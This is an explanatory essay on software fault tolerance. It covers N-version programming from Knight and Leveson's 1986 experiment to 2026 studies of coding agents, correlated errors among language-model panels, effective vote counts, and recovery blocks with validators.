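Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, each working alone. Each program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and produces 241 yes-or-no outputs. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

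Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count is about 100 standard deviations higher. All the shared faults in the first analysis involved students from both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain those faults.

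Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds. More than one student forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and these students tested only for the same direction. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

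Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Alternatively, compilers and testing may catch one-off slips but miss misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing would improve programs but make their remaining faults more alike.

### The dispute over the experiment

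Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the experiment for several years. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they objected to the "casual programming process", the "classroom programmers", the small problem and the short acceptance test, and argued that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the faults. The critics' own experiment with six programs had revealed 82 faults before acceptance, only two of them identical.

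In their reply of about 1990, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had caused failures on the same input. The critics had not tested for independence in any of their published experiments, and the failure rates they did report were higher than those of the students' programs. Knight and Leveson also thought that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same program. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a group from several universities, led by David Eckhardt of NASA and including one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* analysed 20 programs from a process close to the one the critics recommended, and also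 rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

One of the critics argued that a system has not failed when two of its three programs are wrong in different ways, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has not done its job. Who is right depends on the application. An assistant that can pass the question to a member of staff has a safe state, so a vote without a winner is a detected failure and does little harm. An aircraft that needs a control signal at that moment may have no such option.

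The argument about independence drew attention away from how much voting had helped. On average, a single student's program failed on 702 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson's table of coincident failures implies that a majority vote among three programs, averaged over all possible trios, would have failed on about 37, or one-nineteenth as many. The improvement would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not show the method to be useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

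### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Cost had always limited the method, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. A coding agent, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code, can produce a version for very little. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

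| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per vote of three | 37 | 131 |

One Python program makes the agents look misleadingly independent compared with the students. It failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 programs combined, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected if the programs failed independently. This raises the expected number, so the agents' programs failed together only 3.7 times as often as expected, against ten times for the students' programs. Within a single language, the agents' programs failed together between 17 and 155 times as often as independence predicts.

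The agents' programs were better individually than the students', but a vote among three of the agents' programs failed more than three times as often as a vote among three of the students' (last row of the table). No more than eight of the 27 students' programs failed together on any input. Of the agents' programs, 21 failed at least once, and the number of matching pairs that Ron and colleagues report implies that 16 of those 21 failed on the same 419 inputs. Any three-program vote that included two of these 16 would fail on all 419.

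Using different languages and different agents made only a modest difference. Ron's group found that, among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when the same agent had written both, and 55% did when different agents had. The models may have learned from much of the same text, and some belong to the same family. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the agent and the language changed the method's difficulty function only a little.

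Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844, or 68%, never failed. That figure is less impressive given that 56% of single programs never failed either. Two flawless programs always outvote the third, and 10,296 of the 11,844 trios had at least two. In the other 1,548, at least two programs had faults, but voting cancelled every failure. Those 1,548 made up 22% of all trios with at least two faulty programs.

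Leaving out the one very bad program would have achieved most of the fall in average failures from 387 to 131, bringing the average down to 173 without any voting. That program was unlikely to have been included, because its failure rate of about 1% gave it only a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. A thousand tests would almost certainly have caught it. The fault in the 16 identical programs causes failures less often, so it would take about 7,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

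### How much comes from the specification

In their abstract and conclusion, Ron's group trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Their detailed analysis gives much more support to difficulty than to ambiguity. Most of the shared failures concern two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The specification is clear on this, but many programs got the geometry wrong. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault answers that they don't.

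Ron and colleagues identify a real ambiguity in only two other conditions, which compare angles. The specification leaves open whether to measure the angle on the inside or the outside. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but every program had to use a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the choice changes the result in some borderline cases. Forty years earlier, rounding had caused errors in the programs of students who compared cosines. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults they found came from the specification, whose ambiguities had been removed after an earlier experiment.

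Specifications may still be a major cause of common failures in practice. Both experiments judged the programs against a reference program written to the same specification, so if the specification had asked for the wrong thing, every program that complied would have counted as correct. An earlier experiment in Los Angeles used three specifications in three different notations, but one person wrote all of them. For the airline's assistant, last year's refund policy is a mistake of this sort, and separate authors working from that page would not correct it, however many there were. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 for a related reason. Separate development would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that bring mistakes in requirements to light.

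### Twelve models on 224 problems

One radar program is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding models in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, using three prompt styles and making five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as the earlier experiments had dropped programs that failed acceptance tests. They measured how often a single program, or a majority vote among several, passed every remaining test on a problem.

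The average program scored 0.88, a vote of three scored 0.90 and a vote of five scored 0.91. Nogueira's group divided the gain from voting by the gain the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently, and got 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. By these figures, five versions that failed independently would have scored roughly 0.95.

The choice of model mattered most. Voting among three programs achieved 0.27 of the possible gain when one model wrote them all and 0.44 when different models did. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Relative to what independent failures would give, the best results came from pairing GPT-OSS, a strong open model from OpenAI, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model whose failures overlapped least with those of GPT-OSS. For one pair of weak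 models, voting among five programs did worse than the average single program.

On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, about 72% did. These calculations treat all tests within a group as equally difficult, so some of the overlap comes from variation in difficulty, which is the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. This variation can make programs fail together even when they don't contain the same mistake.

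The researchers read about 650 faulty programs to see whether those that failed on the same inputs shared a fault. Many did. One problem could be solved with a direct formula, but many programs counted through the steps one at a time and ran out of time on the same large inputs. More surprisingly, programs that failed on different inputs often shared a fault too. In a problem about which cells of a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same basic error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A developer who saw only the 16 patterns might conclude that the programs were diverse.

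Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence, because real software has vaguer requirements and more connections between its parts. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost. Among the models they tested, the stronger ones had failures that overlapped less with those of other models than the weaker ones did, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed together.

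### The average version or the best one

The two 2026 studies draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Ron's group compared voting with the average program and recommends voting. Nogueira's group made the same comparison but also compared voting with the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and no combination beat it. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. Nogueira's group advises developers to measure the strongest single model before paying for several.

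Both can be right, since a majority vote can fail much less often than its average member and still fail more often than its best one. Suppose that one program fails on 2% of demands and two others on 15% each, all independently. The vote fails on 2.8% of demands, about a quarter of the 10.7% average, but it does worse than the first program alone because the two weaker programs sometimes outvote it. The vote beats the best program only if the other two each fail on less than 12.5% of demands. When failures overlap, as they do in practice, the weaker programs usually have to fail even less often.

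The quality of the versions can matter more than their diversity. In Nogueira's data, groups of five programs from a single model averaged 0.94 and mixed groups averaged 0.91, although voting achieved a smaller share of its possible gain in the single-model groups. The strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the single-model groups.

In the launch-interceptor experiments, the best single program is even harder to beat by voting. Six students and 27 agent runs produced programs with no failures in a million inputs, so voting could not have improved on them. None of the eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed on any of these inputs, so a developer who had happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing by adding other versions.

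But a developer can choose the best program only if they know which one it is. Ron's group could tell because they had a reference program that gave the right answer to every input, and a developer with such a program could use that instead. Nogueira's group identified the best model using the same problems they scored it on, which slightly inflates its score. A vote can be taken without knowing the right answers. If a developer has three programs that have passed all the available tests and can't tell which is best, using one of them means picking at random, so it is fair to compare the vote with the programs' average.

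Voting can also limit the failures that result from choosing bad programs. Ron's worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst of the 17,296 trios failed 419 times. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios of the students' programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The money for extra versions might do more good elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues observe that improving one program by testing gets harder over time, because the frequent faults show up first and each later correction removes a rarer one. At IBM, a third of the faults in one large set of problem reports each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. At that stage, a second version may be the cheaper improvement, even if it shares half of the first one's failures. In 1990, Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming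 with other uses of the same effort. Coding agents have since cut the cost of writing both extra versions and more tests for a single version, but neither of the 2026 studies compares the two.

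## How many independent opinions several models provide

If a developer puts a question to nine models and takes the majority answer, the nine votes are worth fewer than nine independent ones when the models tend to be wrong on the same questions. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to, and for recent panels of nine or more models the result is about two. Whether such a panel is still worth paying for depends on what the developer would use instead.

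### The effective number of votes

Mark each of a model's answers 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two models' marks, φ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If each model is wrong with probability q, then

P(both wrong) = q² + φ · q(1 − q).

For example, if two models each get 32.5% of questions wrong (q = 0.325) and the correlation between their errors is φ = 0.391, both are wrong on 19.1% of questions, compared with 10.6% if their errors were independent.

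When n models vote, the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. Its variance is q(1 − q)/n if the errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general form, which multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)φ, where φ is now the average over all pairs of models. The votes of a correlated panel therefore vary as much as those of a smaller independent panel, whose size is

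effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

Nine models with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/φ, here 2.56. Adding more models cannot raise it above that limit unless they lower the average correlation.

The effective number describes how much the votes vary, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose questions have two possible answers and models are wrong 25% of the time on each of two tests. On the first test, the chance of error is 5% for half the questions and 45% for the rest. On the second, it is 15% for four fifths of the questions and 65% for the rest. In both cases φ is 0.21, all of it due to differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the limit is 4.7 effective votes. With unlimited models, the majority is always right on the first test and wrong on 20% of the second.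 As *Odds Law* explains, correlation only makes the majority's accuracy improve more slowly as voters are added, unless shared influences make voters more likely to be wrong than right on some questions.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the label most of them chose counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, the figure used above. Kohli repeated the measurement on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two replies.

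| Test | Panel accuracy | Best member | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best judge on the main set, but less accurate than its best judge on the other three sets. It did beat the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the main set. Some judges lowered the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised it by 1.3 percentage points.

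Kohli obtained the predictions by simulating judges that have the same error rates but vote independently. To account for difficulty, the simulation sorts the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. Kohli attributes only 7% of the 22-point shortfall on the main set to difficulty. The true share is probably higher, because items that people find easy can be hard for models. The vote fails whether the models share a misconception or the same items are hard for them, so the distinction matters little to the developer.

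What counts as an error is debatable in these language tasks. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. But 36 of the 51 were among the third of items that people disagreed about most, and on average 35% of the human labellers had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" are defensible readings, but they can't account for the whole result. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the lowest figure of the four tests came from RewardBench, whose answers are fixed.

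More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little. Dawid–Skene, an established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key, lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%. This may be because it treats agreement between correlated judges as evidence that they are right. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Giving less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of others gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on the explanation task. *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests voting within each model family first, so that a family with many members can't dominate. This would have corrected little in Kohli's panel, where the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had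 the highest correlation, at 0.60.

All nine judges date from before 2026, but newer models seem to be similarly correlated. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula, the 15 models were worth 2.0 independent votes on the easy mixture and 2.4 on the harder benchmark.

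### Why accurate models share mistakes

φ registers whether two models are wrong on the same questions, but they may still give different wrong answers. A vote can survive that, because the wrong votes split. It is in more trouble when the models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

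More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim's group allowed for shared companies. In the 71-model data, coming from the same company added 2 percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement on errors, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. In the 349-model data, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture 7.6, and the same above-average accuracy 5.0. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim's group knew of no public statement linking the two models.

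One possible reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so better models prefer them. They also mention research showing that separately built models develop similar internal representations of text. Strong models also make few careless errors, so their remaining errors fall mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option, which may explain part of the effect. Mistakes in the answer key would add to the agreement, because every model that knows the right answer would give it and be marked wrong. The pattern may not extend to all tasks. When Nogueira's group had models write programs, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

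*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some questions were unfair. Two asked about a resolution whose text the prompt didn't include, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

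The models averaged 74.6% and the majority vote beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that voting does not help. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence for their inference that the group "knows" answers which voting fails to recover.

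Free-response questions test a group of models better than multiple-choice questions do. When Josef Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form, every model in the pool failed on 12.7% of them. A vote can't be right when every model is wrong, so voting among these models could be right on at most 87.3% of the questions. This limit can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs of models alone. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted rate.

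### A different model or a different company

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested what a developer would gain by replacing one model with another, which comparisons between existing models can't show. The paper's larger aim is to certify reliability without assuming independence. The experiment consisted of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored both agents. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran another copy of Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a Google model (Gemma 3 12B), for 6,000 missions each.

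| Second agent | Missions where either failed | Share of these where both failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,418 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 3,112 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 2,501 | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents ran copies of the same model, the first failed on 39% of missions and the second on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. By the formula for effective votes, the two copies were equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

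The middle column misleadingly suggests that a second company makes matters worse. Ministral is weaker than the other two models and failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers the share of failures that both agents had in common. The odds ratio corrects for this by dividing the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Independent agents would score 1. On this measure, changing the model substantially reduced the association between the agents' failures, and changing the company as well made no significant further difference. After either change, the failures were still so closely linked that the pair was worth only 1.10 to 1.15 votes.

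Some joint failures may have come from a bad handover, because the second agent worked from the first one's output. That can't be the main reason, since in smaller tests where the agents received each mission separately, both copies still failed on 83 to 85% of the missions where at least one did. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tried only one replacement of each kind, and all three models were small. Bhardwaj and colleagues also note that each replacement changed both the model's identity and its ability, so they can't fully separate the two effects. In a further test, the much stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the second agent, Mistral Small, also failed on all 33.

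Shared failures make a system less reliable when one agent is supposed to cover for another, but more reliable when both must succeed. The two copies both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected if they had failed independently.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain why adding a model from a different family may help so little. They had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula for P(both wrong), φ affects only the second term. The first term is the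 product of the two error rates, which stays the same however different the models are. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer choosing a second model should consider its accuracy before its maker.

### Shared causes and the voter

Safety engineers account for shared failures with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose three components each fail on 1% of demands. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would fail on 0.03% of demands. If β is 0.1, the shared cause alone causes the vote to fail on 0.1% of demands, and the total is 0.12%, four times as high. Under this model, redundancy cannot bring the failure rate below β times that of a single component, so with β = 0.1 it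 can reduce failures at most tenfold.

The voter is another shared cause of failure, because every answer passes through it. By von Neumann's formula, the system fails at least as often as its voter. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to a program that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and reads off its hazard codes, which stand for warnings such as "highly flammable". GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company might run on its own computers, each read the same saved pages for nine substances ten times. The voter kept each code that most of the models reported.

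No model failed on the two substances that have a single code. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting would have helped a developer who had chosen Qwen without knowing how often it failed, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

The voter's rule for missing replies caused that one failure. Gemini's server had returned an error, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree on each code, but Qwen left out one of the codes for acetone. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voter failed on 5% of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

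Seven substances are too few to show that these models fail independently. Qwen failed every time on three of them, and Gemini's failures were all on one of the other four. The chance that Gemini's substance would be one of Qwen's three was three in seven. If it had been, both models would have failed on the same seven runs and the vote would have failed too, making it no better than Gemini alone.

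Varying β made little difference to the estimates. Even β = 1 raised the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. Tunctürk and colleagues define β as a share of the best model's failures, and the best model, GPT-5-mini, had none in the test, so even a large β added little. The definition excludes any cause that affects only the two weaker models, which could then outvote the best one. All three models also read the same page, and if it had been out of date, like the airline's refund policy, they would probably have agreed on the wrong codes.

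### When a panel is worth its price

As with separately written programs, a vote makes most sense when the developer can't tell which model is best, and even a sizeable test may not show this. Using 305 legal questions, Manrique and colleagues showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than every other model they tested, but they couldn't reliably rank the next three. A vote can guard against choosing a poor model, and also against a model that was the best when the developer tested it but has since become worse.

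A panel for this purpose can be small. With φ = 0.391, two models are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes, three to 1.68, five to 1.95 and nine to 2.18. The third model adds about as much as the sixth through ninth combined.

Panels work best when their members are of similar quality, because a weak majority then can't outvote a strong minority. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared two ways of choosing among 12 answers from one model. One took the most common answer, and the other took the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel's choice was right 72.6% of the time and the most common answer 65.4%. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the difference was 2.6 points and could have been due to chance. The panel does best where wrong answers can differ widely from one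 another, as they do in mathematics.

Disagreement within a panel can also signal a possible error, which a single answer from the best model can't do. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If the system accepted only unanimous answers and sent everything else to a person, undetected errors would fall from 28% of all items to 2.9%. Accepting the same number of items at random would leave about 9%. However, people would have to handle 68% of the items, and 90.9% is far below the 99.98% that nine independent judges would achieve when they all agreed.

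How well disagreement among models warns of an error depends on the subject. All the models in Ning Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems in one mathematics benchmark, 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of a broad multiple-choice test. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined a medical system whose models vote in rounds until they agree. Of 746 exam questions on which they agreed immediately, they got 100 wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share a preference that has little to do with the facts. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted from screenshots which version of a web page would do better with real visitors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.74 to 0.88 with one another and about 0.2 with the real results.

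A system can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking each question both ways. The airline could ask two models whether its policy allows a refund after travel and, separately, whether it rules one out. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues tested this method with pairs of opposite claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct response when there is no answer key.

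## Checking an answer and trying again

Voting compares answers only with one another, so it accepts any mistake that most of them share. A validator checks a single answer against something else, such as a set of tests or a source document, and can reject it no matter how many samples agree with it. If the validator rejects the answer, the program generates another. The benefit of retrying depends mainly on how often the validator accepts wrong answers, and extra attempts can't make up for a validator that accepts too many.

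### The recovery block

Software engineers worked out this arrangement in the 1970s. Brian Randell introduced the *recovery block* in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted in 1978) to deal with errors left in a program's design, not just hardware breakdowns. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, describes its parts in a report for NASA. A block has one acceptance test and usually several *alternates*, which are different programs for the same job. The computer then works as follows:

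1. It runs the first alternate and applies the acceptance test to the result.
2. If the result fails the test, or the alternate crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores every changed variable to its earlier value and runs the next alternate.
3. If the last alternate fails too, the whole block fails, and the surrounding program may try an alternate of its own.

In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program sorts a list of numbers. The acceptance test checks that the result is in order and that its sum hasn't changed. Checking that the result contains the same numbers as the original list would take more computation. The simpler test catches most mistakes, but it would accept 2, 3, 4 as the sorted version of 4, 1, 4.

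If each alternate errs 1% of the time and the test misses one error in ten, the first alternate produces an undetected error 0.1% of the time. A second alternate runs only after a detected error, so it adds less than 0.001%, and a third adds almost nothing. Extra alternates make the block less likely to end without a result, but they barely change the rate of undetected errors. Only a better test or better alternates can lower that rate.

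This calculation assumes that the alternates and the test fail independently. Melliar-Smith warned that recovery blocks do not protect against shared design errors, and expected these to make up much of the remaining faults in well-tested flight-control software. Testing removes the other faults first, and it usually includes the same checks as the acceptance test. A wrong specification is worse, because testing, mathematical proof and recovery blocks all assume the specification is correct.

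### From alternates to new samples

Many programs built on LLMs use the same loop. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes one such program, which writes scripts for engineering simulations. A 27-billion-parameter model on a local workstation writes a script, and the simulation software runs it. If the run fails, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can read the error log and write a new script. The surrounding program, not the model, controls when the loop stops, and it allows at most three extra rounds.

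The stronger model acts as a second alternate here. Many loops have no second alternate and sample the same model again, which helps only with random errors. A recovery block hides the failed attempt from the next alternate, whereas an LLM usually sees its rejected answer and the reason for the rejection. An error message that names a missing variable can make the next attempt much more likely to succeed, but telling the model only that its answer is wrong can do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that chemistry models, when told they were wrong, abandoned 22 to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. A validator's false alarms can therefore turn right answers into wrong ones.

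Restoring the earlier state is easy when the model has only written text, which the program can discard, but harder when an agent has already changed a booking or sent a message. *DART* (2026) compares rerunning an agent's whole task with returning to a saved checkpoint, including cases where the agent must keep work that later steps depend on. When several processes exchange information, undoing one may require undoing the others, and a single error can leave the whole group with no usable point to return to. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper named this the domino effect. Because actions can be hard to undo, an airline's program should validate a refund before paying it.

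Avizienis pointed out that recovery blocks also need a test written for each job, while voting can use one general rule. Using an LLM to judge answers removes much of this work because a developer can describe the requirements in ordinary language, but the judge may misinterpret them or make the same mistake as the model it checks.

### What different validators can establish

Validators differ in the evidence they use. The first three in the table apply fixed rules, and the last three depend on a trained model's judgement. Comparison with sources can use either method.

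| Validator | What acceptance can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | The required fields are present and have permitted values | Whether the values are true |
| Execution against tests | A program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the theorem is the one wanted |
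| Comparison with retrieved sources | The sources contain or support the claim | Whether the sources are correct and current |
| Trained verifier | The answer resembles answers labelled as right | Whether it is right, especially on unfamiliar inputs |
| Another LLM as judge | A second model found no fault | Whether both models share a mistake |
| The same model reviewing itself | The model keeps its answer on a second look | Whether it lacked the necessary knowledge both times |

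*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) combines several of these in HAIMEDA, a system that helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. Ordinary code compares dates, identifiers and numbers with the source. It accepts the same date in a different notation, but rejects an identifier that ends in the letter O where the source has a zero. For free text, a neural network scores how close each statement's meaning is to the source. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements. A statement can also be similar to the source without being supported by it, as "Refunds are available after travel" is to "Refunds are not available after travel".

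A proof checker, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, is much stricter. Someone must first translate the theorem into that language, and the translation can be wrong. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. A mathematician who overlooks this rule could get a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended. A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

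### How accurate the released answers are

Let p be the chance that the generator's answer to an input is right, *a* the chance that the validator accepts a right answer, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A single attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability pa and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)b. The share of released answers that are right is therefore

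pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.8, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.76/0.80, or 95%. On a harder input, with p = 0.1 and the same validator, it is 0.095/0.275, or about 35%. Most of the accepted answers are then wrong, because far more of the answers being checked were wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that retrying does not change this share for a given input. Each attempt passes with probability s = pa + (1 − p)b, so the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Retrying raises right and wrong releases in the same proportion. On the harder input, the system releases a wrong answer 18% of the time with one attempt, 41% with up to three and 63% with up to ten. Without the retries, most of these wrong answers would have been detected failures, which a fallback could have handled.

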